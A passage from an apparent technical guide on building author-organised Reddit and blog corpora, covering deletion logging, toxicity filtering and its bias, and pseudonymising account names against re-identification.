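Soldaini and colleagues did not need author histories, so they built a different kind of corpus, with the post as its unit. They started from 378 million Reddit posts from 2005 to 2023 and trained small models on three arrangements: each post as a separate document, comments from a thread joined into dialogues, and whole threads. Separate posts gave the best results, perhaps because of the artificial formatting in joined threads. They did not try grouping posts by author, so this result is not evidence against human language modelling.

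They dropped comments that were shorter than 500 characters or had fewer than three votes, along with deleted posts and posts that moderators had removed. The length rule would badly damage a user-attributed corpus. LHLC's Reddit posts average about 490 bytes, or slightly fewer characters, and a few long posts usually raise such an average, so the rule would probably remove well over half of them. It would remove all five of u4817's posts. The vote rule would remove people's unpopular remarks and leave a flattering selection of their posts.

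Soldaini and colleagues deduplicated Dolma partly to remove "copypasta", text that users paste repeatedly for comic effect. They describe the deduplication in one place as working on whole posts and in another as working on paragraphs. The difference is minor when posts are treated as separate documents, but in author histories, paragraph-level removal would strip an author's regular sign-off from every post except the first. Dolma protects people more than LHLC does because it leaves out author links, but the protection is incomplete because its metadata include thread identifiers that can lead back to the original discussion.

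### Counts to log

At every step, the builder should log how many posts and how many authors the corpus lost. The two numbers can differ widely: removing one bot might cost 5,000 posts and one author, while a language filter that deletes a single post from each of 5,000 people who were exactly at the minimum costs 5,000 authors. Some steps need further counts:

| Step | What to log besides posts and authors lost |
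|---|---|
| Deleted and empty posts | Posts with a placeholder instead of an author name |
| Bots and shared accounts | Accounts removed by each rule, and errors in a sample checked by hand |
| Activity limits | Authors below the minimum at the start and again at the end |
| Language | Losses by post length, and authors who lost more than half their posts |
| Links and encoding | Posts changed, and posts with nothing left except tags |
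| Deduplication | Copies within authors, across authors and across platforms, and how often each text occurred |
| Training and test split | Authors and posts on each side, and near-duplicates between them |

Jones and colleagues sampled 11,698 Twitter accounts and had 10,924 left after removing non-English tweets and retweets, a loss of 774 accounts, or 6.6 percent. They report the two filters together, so it is unclear how many of those people wrote in another language and how many only retweeted.

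The log should contain only counts, because a list of posts that matched across platforms would also show which accounts probably belong to the same person.

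## Filtering toxic posts from a corpus organised by author

Most builders remove abusive and hateful posts so that the model is less likely to write similar ones. LHLC's builders did this too, though their paper gives no threshold. In an ordinary corpus, a wrongly deleted document is one loss among millions, but in a user-attributed corpus the losses are concentrated on particular people, because a classifier that misreads someone's dialect or favourite subject will do so in post after post.

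"Toxic" has no agreed meaning. The best-known definition comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, and covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the people who labelled the service's training data used a looser rule, under which either rudeness or the likelihood of driving people away was enough. Hate speech is narrower, since it attacks people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. A corpus builder has to decide what to remove before choosing a tool, because a tool made for one purpose can do badly at another. When researchers compared Perspective's ratings of tweets from the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility, its F1 score (which combines precision and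 recall, with 1 as perfect) never rose above 0.33.

### Word lists, classifiers and language-model judges

The simplest filter flags every post that contains a word from a list. This takes little computing power and is easy to repeat exactly, but it can't distinguish an insult from a quotation. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran two lists over web pages and counted the most common matches. One list, which the builders of the web corpus C4 used, mostly caught sexual words, but "dick", one of its top five matches, is also a man's name. The top five matches for the other, a hate-speech list, included the phrase "married to" and the word "slave", which also appears on pages about the history of slavery.

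A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built classifiers for Apertus, a Swiss family of open language models, and describe them in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*. They started from texts rated for five kinds of harm: violence or abuse, and bias about origin, gender or sexuality, religion, or ability. They labelled a text toxic if any rating was above zero, so a mild stereotype and a death threat got the same label. For each of nine languages, they used equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples. An existing multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, turned each text into a list of numbers, and a small neural network learned to use those numbers to distinguish toxic texts from harmless ones.

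A language-model judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) built one on OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. Its instructions distinguish "toxic" pages, such as one that romanticises suicide, from "topical" ones, such as advice on preventing it. Running a large model over a whole corpus is expensive, so they trained a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on the judge's labels for about 253,000 web pages. HarmFormer labels a text as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm.

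The group compared these tools on a public set of 522 toxic and 1,158 harmless short texts. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the tool flagged. The false-positive rate in the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.82 | 0.55 | 5% |
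| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's open moderation model) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 29% |
| Judge on GPT-4 Omni | 0.72 | 0.91 | 16% |
| HarmFormer | 0.64 | 0.84 | 21% |

The last column matters most for author histories. The harmless texts in a moderation test are probably harder to classify than everyday posts, so the rates should be lower on a real corpus, but whoever builds the corpus has to measure them.

HarmFormer's own headline figures are better, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81, but the test labels came from the judge it imitates. For hate and violence, precision falls to 0.59 and recall to 0.44. Most of the false alarms were pages that reported hateful statements without endorsing them. On a forum, the equivalent is a post describing abuse that its author received.

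A judge's recall also depends heavily on the model behind it. On 491 web pages labelled by two experts, the judge had a recall of 0.79 with GPT-4 Omni, 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B, using the same instructions each time. Current models are far stronger than these, but a builder who changes the model still needs to repeat the test.

### Turning a score into a decision

The usual rule is a fixed threshold: remove every post that scores above, say, 0.7. It is tempting to read such a score as a 70 percent chance that the post is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, which no real corpus resembles. Suppose a score $s$ is exactly right for that half-and-half mixture. In a corpus where a share $\pi$ of posts is toxic, the probability that the post is toxic is then

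$$p = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

When 3 percent of posts are toxic, a post scoring 0.7 has about a 7 percent chance of being toxic, and one scoring 0.8 has an 11 percent chance. The score has to reach 0.97 before the post is as likely to be toxic as harmless. Real scores rarely fit the formula this closely, so it shows only the size of the problem. A threshold that worked in another study is weak evidence of what will work for a new corpus, and builders should set their own by labelling a sample of posts by hand.

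Text length also affects filtering, because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. LHLC's blog entries average about 286 tokens, or more than 1,000 characters, so Perspective would have ignored over half of a typical entry. Mendu and colleagues worked around the limit by cutting texts into 500-character pieces and taking the highest score. This gives a long harmless post more chances to be wrongly removed. If 2 percent of harmless pieces exceed the threshold, a harmless post of ten pieces has about an 18 percent chance of removal, assuming independent errors.

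The alternative is to remove a fixed share of documents. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed the 5 percent with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, out of the corpus's 1,811. They exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational pages. Because the rule uses only the ranking within a language, it removes the same share of German and French documents even if a classifier consistently gives German higher scores.

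Removing a fixed share of posts takes no account of how many are toxic. If 3 percent of a million posts are toxic, removing the top 5 percent deletes at least 20,000 harmless ones, even with a perfect classifier. Applying the rule to each platform separately would delete one in twenty StackExchange answers, even if all of them were polite, and might leave a lot of abuse in a rough forum. Applying it to each author would be worse, because everyone with 200 posts would lose ten. The rule is useful for removing differences between languages, but the share needs to be based on a hand-labelled sample in each language.

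### What replaces the Perspective API

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, so the service is unsuitable for a new corpus. Existing users can keep using it until then, but Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

Perspective illustrates a risk of any hosted classifier, which is that its owner can change it or shut it down. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 29 that filtered training data with it. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which halved the number that counted as toxic. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun a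 filter that relied on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so later tools can still be compared with it on those texts.

Perspective has no direct successor. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind its "latest" label can change without notice, and unannounced model changes also caused problems for Perspective's users. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are downloadable and let builders write their own definition of what to flag, so the wording of that definition needs to be tested and recorded. In a support thread for the forum software Discourse, users who asked about Perspective's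 closure were advised to switch to general language models.

A downloadable toxicity model is a better choice for a corpus builder than a hosted service. The builder can keep the exact copy, record the threshold and run the same filter again in five years. The posts also stay on the builder's own machines. LHLC's builders filtered for toxicity before anonymising, and anyone who follows that order with a hosted service sends a company posts that still contain names.

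### What a filter does to an author history

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 posts and 3 percent of them are toxic. A classifier catches 80 percent of the toxic posts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones, and the builder deletes every post it flags.

| | Toxic posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 30,000 | 970,000 |
| Removed | 24,000 | 19,400 |
| Kept | 6,000 | 950,600 |

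The filter reduces the toxic share from 3 percent to 0.6 percent. But 45 percent of the posts it deletes are harmless, because harmless posts are much more common than toxic ones. With HarmFormer's figures from the table of tools, the same corpus would lose about 25,000 toxic posts and over 200,000 harmless ones.

An author with 200 harmless posts loses four on average. If the classifier misreads that person's way of writing and the false-positive rate is 6 percent, the loss is twelve. Someone with exactly 50 posts, in a corpus where 50 is the minimum, has a 64 percent chance of losing at least one and dropping out altogether. At 6 percent, the chance is 95 percent. (These chances assume independent errors. In practice the errors cluster, so some authors lose nothing and others lose far more than the average.)

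Deleting posts also changes what the model learns from those that remain. Suppose u4817, the invented author from the first section, had followed the April question about the power cut with an angry complaint about the electricity company, full of swearing, and then with "Sorry about earlier. Lights are back on." If the filter deletes the complaint, the model has to predict the apology without the post that best explains it. In the formula for human language modelling, the state $U_{1:t-1}$ no longer includes that post when the model predicts $W_t$.

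Filtering out toxic posts does more harm than deleting posts at random. The model's state for each author is meant to track that person's changing moods, and a toxicity filter deletes many of the posts that show anger. The remaining posts make the author seem calmer than they were. That may be acceptable in a model meant to help people write, but it is a serious fault in one meant to simulate how people behave.

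### Dropping, masking and labelling

Deleting the post is the simplest option, and it suits threats and slurs aimed at a person, which few builders would want to keep in any form. If the builder marks the gap with a tag, it should be the same tag used for posts removed for other reasons, such as the language they are written in, so that readers of the corpus can't use it to identify abusive authors. The builder should also assign position numbers after filtering, because missing numbers would show how many posts each author lost.

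Deleting all of an author's posts makes sense for accounts that do little except harass people, since their remaining posts are often replies in the same quarrels. The decision must depend on the share of posts flagged. If a single flagged post were enough, the classifier in the worked example would cause 98 percent of harmless authors with 200 posts to be removed. A threshold of more than 10 percent flagged would remove almost none of them at a false-positive rate of 2 percent, and about one in a hundred at 6 percent. Someone should read a sample of each account's posts before it is deleted.

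Masking replaces offensive words with a tag and keeps the rest of the post, so the author's history stays whole and a post that swears once about a broken valve loses almost nothing. But masking misses hostility expressed in ordinary words, and readers can often guess the masked word. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers some indirect support for removing less than a whole document. In its experiments on medical knowledge, removing individual tokens made a model easier to control in later training, while removing whole documents made it harder. The paper warns that toxicity is a different case, because the words in toxic sentences also appear in harmless ones.

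Rewriting a toxic post with a language model is a poor fit for author histories, even though it looks gentler than masking, because the model trained on the corpus would learn to associate the author's code with the rewriting model's style.

If builders keep a toxic post and label it, the model can learn from it with the label as a guide. In one such method (Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023), builders attach a toxicity score or a short sentence to each training text, and users later ask for text with the non-toxic label. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the model read high-risk text but doesn't reward it for producing that text. The model still has to predict the harmless text that follows, so it has to make sense of the high-risk text. In the paper's experiments, models became better at recognising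 toxic content without writing more of it.

This idea carries over neatly to human language modelling. Give each post a switch $m_t$, which is 0 for flagged posts and 1 for all others, and train the model to minimise

$$L = -\sum_{t} m_t \,\log Pr(W_t \mid U_{1:t-1})$$

The model is never trained to write u4817's furious complaint, but the complaint stays in $U$ and explains the apology. A false positive also does much less harm, because the wrongly flagged post still serves as context. However, the corpus still contains the toxic posts, along with a label that is effectively a judgement of each author. A builder who trains a model privately can accept that, but one who publishes the corpus should delete the labels and the worst posts first.

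### Whose posts disappear

Toxicity classifiers are sensitive to who is writing or being written about. In 2018, Jigsaw staff reported that their classifier, Perspective, scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Studies from 2019 and 2021 found that classifiers flag African-American English more often, and other studies from 2021 found the same for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. Hartmann and colleagues, who review this work, add that classifiers often mislabel replies defending a group as hate, yet miss hostility that takes background knowledge to recognise. Scores also vary by language. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97.

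These systems are old, and a newer classifier may do better, but a builder won't see the problem in an average false-positive rate. Suppose the overall rate is 2 percent, as before, but a tenth of the harmless posts come from people whose dialect produces a rate of 6 percent. Their posts then make up 30 percent of the harmless posts lost, and everyone else's rate is below 1.6 percent. Jigsaw never documented who labelled Perspective's data or what instructions the labellers had, so outsiders could measure such gaps but not explain them.

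Stranisci and Hardmeier studied the effect on training corpora directly. They read 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the ways of keeping out harmful text into eight groups, from trusting a source such as Wikipedia to blocking websites. Documentation had got worse over time, as recent reports often included only a sentence or two on filtering, while earlier ones came with the filters themselves. They also tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each. A program found people's names in the pages and looked them up in a database of 10.8 million people, built from Wikidata, that lists gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions each filter removed.

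| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
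| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that C4's word list, Dolma's classifier and Profanity-check (an open classifier for offensive language) removed mentions of Western women at two to four times the rate for Western men. They conclude that word lists and classifiers always affect women most, although the difference for Perspective was negligible. Part of the gap reflects what the pages were about, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. The study doesn't establish how many of the removals were mistakes.

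The filters also disagreed about what is harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The last two filters, which keep pages that resemble a supposedly good source, could not replace a toxicity filter. The one that uses Wikipedia as that source discarded 15 percent of the text but kept at least 90 percent of the sentences that other filters had flagged.

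The study counts people mentioned on web pages, most of them well known. With a user-attributed corpus, the builder can count authors instead and calculate the share of posts that each one lost. The builder can then read a sample of posts from the authors who lost the largest share and look for a pattern, such as a dialect, a subject or a habit of quoting insults. Author links could also improve the filtering decisions, since someone's other posts may show that they use a slur about themselves. But the builder would then have to infer, and perhaps record, an author's ethnicity or sexuality. Reading a small sample by hand reveals much the same errors with far less sensitive data.

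### What filtering does to the trained model

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), removing the toxic or hateful sentences from a small training corpus, 3.39 percent of the total, significantly reduced the model's measured bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences harmed performance by the same amount but reduced bias less, so the larger reduction in bias came from removing the toxic content itself. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting introduced that model's own style and biases.

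The best evidence on the other side comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained a series of 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same clean web text from C4, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. Models trained on more 4chan text were steadily better at recognising toxic statements. They also generated more toxic text, until the researchers applied one of several corrections. The table compares no 4chan text with 10 percent, the best amount. Scores run from 0 to 100 on two standard sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and lower is better.

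| Correction after training | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |

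Steering means shifting the model's internal activity, while it writes, away from the direction that represents toxicity. Li and colleagues explain their result by how cleanly a model represents the concept. A model has more concepts to store than it has separate directions to store them in, so directions overlap. They measure a concept's entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

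where $v_i$ is the concept's direction, a vector of length 1, and $v_j$ is that of any other concept. At 0 the concept stands apart from all others, and at 1 it shares its direction with one of them. In a toy model, a concept that was rare in the training data was heavily entangled, and became less so as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is entangled with, say, informal speech, pushing the model away from one also damages the other.

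The experiment is well controlled, but the models are small, the added text comes from an extreme source, and Perspective scored the outputs. The gain from fine-tuning on good examples is slight. The benefit appears only with a correction, so anyone who uses the model straight from pretraining gets the more toxic version.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, measured how often models complied with harmful requests. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it, then gave them safety training followed by ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics. The model trained on all the text complied with 38.8 percent of the requests, while the one trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8 percent. Adding moderately harmful text rewritten to explain the dangers lowered the rate to 33.6 percent, and also adding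 refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0 percent. Compliance with harmful requests isn't the same as toxicity, but the result weakens the assumption that cleaner data always makes a safer model.

Filtering seems to work better against specialist knowledge than against toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats left models without that knowledge even after attempts to restore it, and considers why toxicity filters don't give the same protection. A likely reason is that a model needs a source to learn a laboratory method, but can form an insult from common words. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also supports keeping some toxic text, but allows for removing especially harmful examples.

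These experiments removed text from corpora without author links, and mostly trained models from scratch. LHLC's builders instead continued the training of Llama 3.1, whose developers, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier, had detected toxic text without removing it. Such a model has already learned what abuse looks like, so it hardly needs more examples from a corpus of 889 million tokens. That weakens the case for keeping toxic posts as examples of abuse, but deleting them would still leave gaps in an author's history. A sensible default is to delete only posts with very high toxicity scores, and to keep the doubtful ones as context that the model reads but isn't trained to produce.

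### Toxicity filtering is not a privacy measure

All five of u4817's posts are polite, so a toxicity filter would keep the mentions of the dialysis ward, the town, the half marathon and Mirel Okstad's full name. The filter may remove a post that reveals someone's address in order to harass them, but it would keep the same address in a friendly invitation.

Developers of general models treat filtering toxic text and removing personal details as separate tasks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used their toxicity classifiers for the first and searched for patterns such as email addresses and bank account numbers for the second. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise lists removing sexual content and removing personal details as different operations.

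Careless filtering can create a new privacy problem if it leaves behind a file of deleted posts sorted by author code and toxicity score, because that file collects the most toxic posts of thousands of people. Hartmann and colleagues published only record identifiers and scores for their 5.9 million texts, and caution that someone may still be able to find the originals from the identifiers. A corpus builder rarely needs to publish either, and can delete the scores for individual posts once the checks are done.

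## Replacing account names with pseudonymous identifiers

Replacing account names with codes takes only a few lines of programming. It fails if an outsider can work out the name from the code, which good methods prevent. It also fails if something else in the corpus reveals the name, such as a post's wording or exact time, and this is much harder to prevent.

### Plain hashes, keyed hashes and random codes

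Suppose that u4817's account was called kettle_of_tarnwick, another invented name. The easiest way to turn the name into a code is a plain hash, in which the builder runs it through a public hash function such as SHA-256, as in exact deduplication. Nobody can run the function backwards, so the code looks safe.

But account names on public sites aren't secret, so an attacker can hash every name on a list of known accounts and check which hashes appear in the corpus. This takes little time, even on slow hardware. *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019), a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes a test in which an ordinary laptop checked all 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses against a SHA-256 hash in 2 minutes 16 seconds. At that speed, checking 100 million account names would take about three seconds.

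A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret:

$$c = \mathrm{HMAC}(K,\ \text{platform} \,\|\, \text{name})$$

Here $c$ is the author's code, $K$ is the secret key, and HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with a hash function. The symbol $\|$ joins the platform's name to the account name. Without $K$, an attacker can't compute the code for any name, so a list of names doesn't help them. ENISA's *Deploying Pseudonymisation Techniques* (2022) describes keyed hashing as robust and plain hashing as weak.

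The key has to be long and random. An attacker who knows one author's name and code can use them to test guesses at the key. At a billion guesses a second, trying every key of eight lower-case letters would take about three and a half minutes. A key of 256 random bits makes this infeasible. The key also has to stay secret, because publishing it with the corpus, as some people do with a "salt", would let an attacker compute the code for any account name.

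The other sound method is to draw a random code for each author and record it in a lookup table. The codes then have no mathematical connection to the names, but they need to be long enough that two authors are unlikely to get the same one, which would merge their histories. With 150,000 authors and 32-bit codes, a builder should expect two or three such pairs. With 64-bit codes, the chance of any such pair is below one in a billion. The same arithmetic applies to shortened hashes.

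Numbering the authors also requires a table, and the numbers can reveal the order in which the builder processed them. If that order follows a public archive, anyone can repeat the numbering, so the builder should shuffle the authors first.

### Who keeps the key or the table

Whoever has the key or the table can name every author, but people who train models on the corpus have no use for either.

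The 2019 report recommends keeping the secret key apart from the data, encrypting the key, restricting who can use it and logging each use. The privacy researcher Olejnik says a common mistake is to write the key into the program that applies it, and he warns against storing keys on the code-sharing site GitHub. Research groups often publish their processing code, so they could easily publish a key written into it.

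A builder can also have another organisation assign the codes and hand over only the coded posts. Several organisations can do this in turn, each applying its own keyed hash to the previous code, so the names stay protected unless every key leaks. *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* describes such chains as common in clinical trials. They add less protection to public posts, because someone on the receiving team could find an author's name by searching for the text.

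Destroying the key or table protects against theft and misuse, but the builder can then no longer match account names to codes. When someone asks for their posts to be deleted, a builder with the key can compute the code for that person's account name and delete everything under it, and a builder with a table can look the code up. Without either, the builder can't find the person's posts by name, add newer posts under the same code, remove posts that the author has since deleted from the platform, or warn people after a data breach.

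Even after the builder has destroyed the key linking names to codes, a person who wants their posts deleted can supply the text of one post. The builder can then search for it, find the person's code and delete their whole history. This works only because the posts are still traceable, so destroying the key doesn't by itself make the corpus anonymous. It achieves even less if the team still has a raw copy with the names.

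A sensible compromise is to announce a period for deletion requests, leave the key with a separate organisation until that period ends, and then destroy the key along with the raw data.

### How much text one code should cover

In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people for researchers to use. It had replaced each account name with a number that stayed the same across three months of searches. One woman had looked for landscapers in her town in Georgia, several people with her surname, and houses sold in a particular neighbourhood. Together these searches pointed to her, though many people could have made any one of them. Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of *The New York Times* worked out who she was, and she confirmed the searches were hers. *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* (Reagle, 2022) lists their report among the known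 cases of outsiders tracing people in published data. AOL withdrew the file within days, but others had already copied it.

Nobody had to reverse AOL's number. A new number for each search would have kept the woman's searches apart, but researchers could then not have studied how people's searches develop. The builder of a user-attributed corpus faces the same choice. European guidelines from 2025 distinguish codes that stay the same everywhere, codes that vary by context and codes that change with each interaction, according to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*. For author histories, the main options are these:

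| One code for each | What the code links | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Person, across platforms | Accounts that the person may have kept separate | Nothing |
| Account on one platform | All posts from that account | Context from the person's other accounts |
| Account and period, such as a year | Posts from the same period | Context from earlier periods |
| Post | Nothing | All author context |

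The best default is a separate code for each account on each platform. Hashing the account name without the platform can accidentally create cross-platform codes. For example, if kettle_of_tarnwick exists on both Reddit and a sailing forum, the two accounts get the same code. This exposes the link if one person owns both accounts, and treats two strangers as one author if not. Including the platform in the hash, as in the formula above, or using a different key for each platform prevents this.

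Codes that change over time give more protection. Suppose the builder gives u4817 a new code on 1 July. The posts about the user's job on a dialysis ward are then under the old code, while those that mention the half marathon and the user's age are under the new one. An attacker can still narrow the later posts down to 31 runners, but can no longer use the job to pick out one of them. This protection is lost if someone links the two sets of posts, perhaps by writing style.

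Splitting an author's history under several codes does less harm when the author wrote a lot. HaRT benefited less from history beyond about 4,000 tokens, so if larger models behave similarly, a builder could split a 20,000-token history into periods of that length with a modest loss. But LHLC's average Reddit author has too little text to split without removing context that the model needs. Builders who split histories should assign authors to the training or test set before changing the codes.

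A model can be personalised without giving each user a stable code. In *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers* (2025), each user's device attaches a list of numbers to a text before uploading it. The device draws new numbers each time from that user's own distribution, in a way that keeps observers from reliably matching them to the user. The method improved accuracy by up to 5.69 percent over a model without personalisation. However, it requires users' devices to take part, so it suits a company with an app better than a researcher collecting old posts. It also doesn't give the model an author's earlier posts in order.

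### Account names inside the posts

Replacing an account name in the author field does not remove it from the text of posts. If kettle_of_tarnwick becomes u4817, another member's post might still thank kettle_of_tarnwick by name, or u4817 might sign off with the original name. The most damaging case is a reply that quotes a post beneath "kettle_of_tarnwick wrote:", because anyone who notices the same sentence under u4817 can link that identifier to the account name.

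While the raw data still exists, the builder should therefore list every account name in it, including those of people whose own posts didn't make it into the corpus. The builder should then search the posts for these names, including in links to profile pages. Some names are ordinary words, and replacing every match for an account called "summer" would damage many sentences about the season. For such names, it is safer to replace only marked mentions, links and the headers of quotations. The search will still miss nicknames and misspellings, which need the methods in the next section.

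A generic tag such as "[USER]" is a better replacement for a mentioned account name than that person's code. Using the code would show who talks to whom, and a network of contacts can identify people even without any text. Reagle cites an experiment in which Narayanan and Shmatikov used an anonymised map of Twitter connections to re-identify a third of the users who also had an account on the photo site Flickr, with an error rate of 12 percent. With the generic tag, however, the model can no longer learn that an author writes differently to a friend than to a stranger.

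For *VeriDark*, Manolache, Brad and colleagues (2022) collected posts from two defunct dark-web marketplace forums and a closed subreddit to test programs that judge whether two texts have the same author. They replaced each account name in the author field with "user" and a number, then deleted all keys, signatures and messages created with PGP, a program for encrypting and signing messages. A PGP public key is a long block of text that belongs to one owner, who may publish it in several places, so it can link accounts more reliably than a user name.

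But they didn't delete account names from the text of the posts. They list user names among the details that people using the data may want to remove before training a model. A thank-you message to a seller can still contain the seller's account name.

### Fields that undo the replacement

Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024), in *The Constant in HATE*, collected about 1.5 million Reddit comments by 511,464 users to study toxic conversations in six languages. They replaced each account name with a random string and a numerical code, and describe this as removing any connection to the individual. However, each comment comes with its text, time, subreddit and discussion title, along with data for reconstructing the thread. Even if the codes are sound, anyone can use these details to find the discussion on Reddit and, if the comment is still there, read the account name above it.

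The same problem affects most of the fields that arrive with downloaded posts:

| Field | How it leads to the account | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Post or thread number | Opens the original page | A new number for the post's place in the author's history |
| Exact time | Matches an entry in an archive | The order of the posts |
| Thread structure | Identifies the discussion, and through it everyone who took part | At most, a tag marking the post as a reply |
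| Profile fields, such as biography, location and joining date | Describe the person or match one public profile | Nothing |

*The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues, 2026) reports that one archive held more than 5.6 billion Reddit comments by 2019. That averages about 13 comments a second across the whole site since 2005, so a time recorded to the second, together with the name of the subreddit, will usually single out one comment.

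Technical fields can link texts by the same author even if the builder publishes no author codes. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) groups nearly 3.2 million chatbot conversations from the public WildChat collection by user, treating each combination of hashed IP address, browser or app type, and language settings as one user. A builder who wants to break author links therefore has to check which combinations of the remaining fields are unique to one person.

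### Finding a post by its wording

Even with all these measures, an attacker can often find the original page, with the account name on it, by typing a sentence from the corpus into a search engine. Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *Don't quote me*, examined 112 health articles based on Twitter data, of which 81 quoted at least one tweet. For 68 of the 81 (84 percent), they found at least one account holder by searching for the quoted text. In *Reporting of Ethical Considerations in Qualitative Research Utilizing Social Media Data*, a review of health research, 52 of the 76 studies that quoted users' posts did so exclusively verbatim, and only 17 of those 52 took steps to hide who had written them.

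Reagle ran a similar test on 22 research reports that quoted Reddit users, using Google, Reddit's own search and a separate archive search. Three reports quoted posts exactly, and he found 38 of their 41 sources. The other 19 claimed to have reworded the posts, but he still found at least one source in 11 of them, and about 40 percent of the sources overall. One report had only added an adjective to a 20-word phrase, and another had only changed the punctuation slightly. Sources were harder to find when researchers had rewritten the text heavily, tested it with their own searches, or drawn on a dozen or more subreddits. He searched by hand and usually checked no more than 20 results, so a more determined attacker would probably have found more.

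The risk is higher in a user-attributed corpus because tracing one post exposes the author's whole history. Suppose a builder rewords every post and only one in twenty is still traceable. An author with 50 posts then has a 92 percent chance of having at least one traceable post, if the chances are independent. An attacker can also choose which posts to try, and would start with the most distinctive ones, such as u4817's sentence about the valve.

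An attacker can search for only one sentence at a time with a search engine, but can match the entire corpus at once against an archive. Hemmatian and colleagues list two Reddit archives, Pushshift and Arctic Shift, that together cover 2005 to 2025. Hemmatian and colleagues describe broad access as discontinued and long-term access as unreliable, but new restrictions don't remove the copies people already have. The methods that find duplicates within a corpus also find posts it shares with an archive. Cleaning gives little protection, since replacing a link with a tag prevents exact matching but not near-duplicate matching.

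Soni and colleagues took LHLC's blog posts from a public corpus. Anyone who matched the posts to that corpus could recover many bloggers' ages and occupations, whatever codes LHLC uses.

### Limiting what a traced post reveals

Manolache and colleagues withheld their raw data and preprocessing code, because the code would have made it easy to rebuild the dataset with the user names and PGP material included. This hinders attackers, but they acknowledge that third parties could still recover the information from the public archives they started from. They also require anyone who wants the data to give a name, an affiliation and a purpose, and to promise to use it ethically. People can ask for examples containing their personal data to be removed. Controlled access reduces the number of people who can attempt a match and leaves a record of who they are, but it also makes research use slower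 and narrower.

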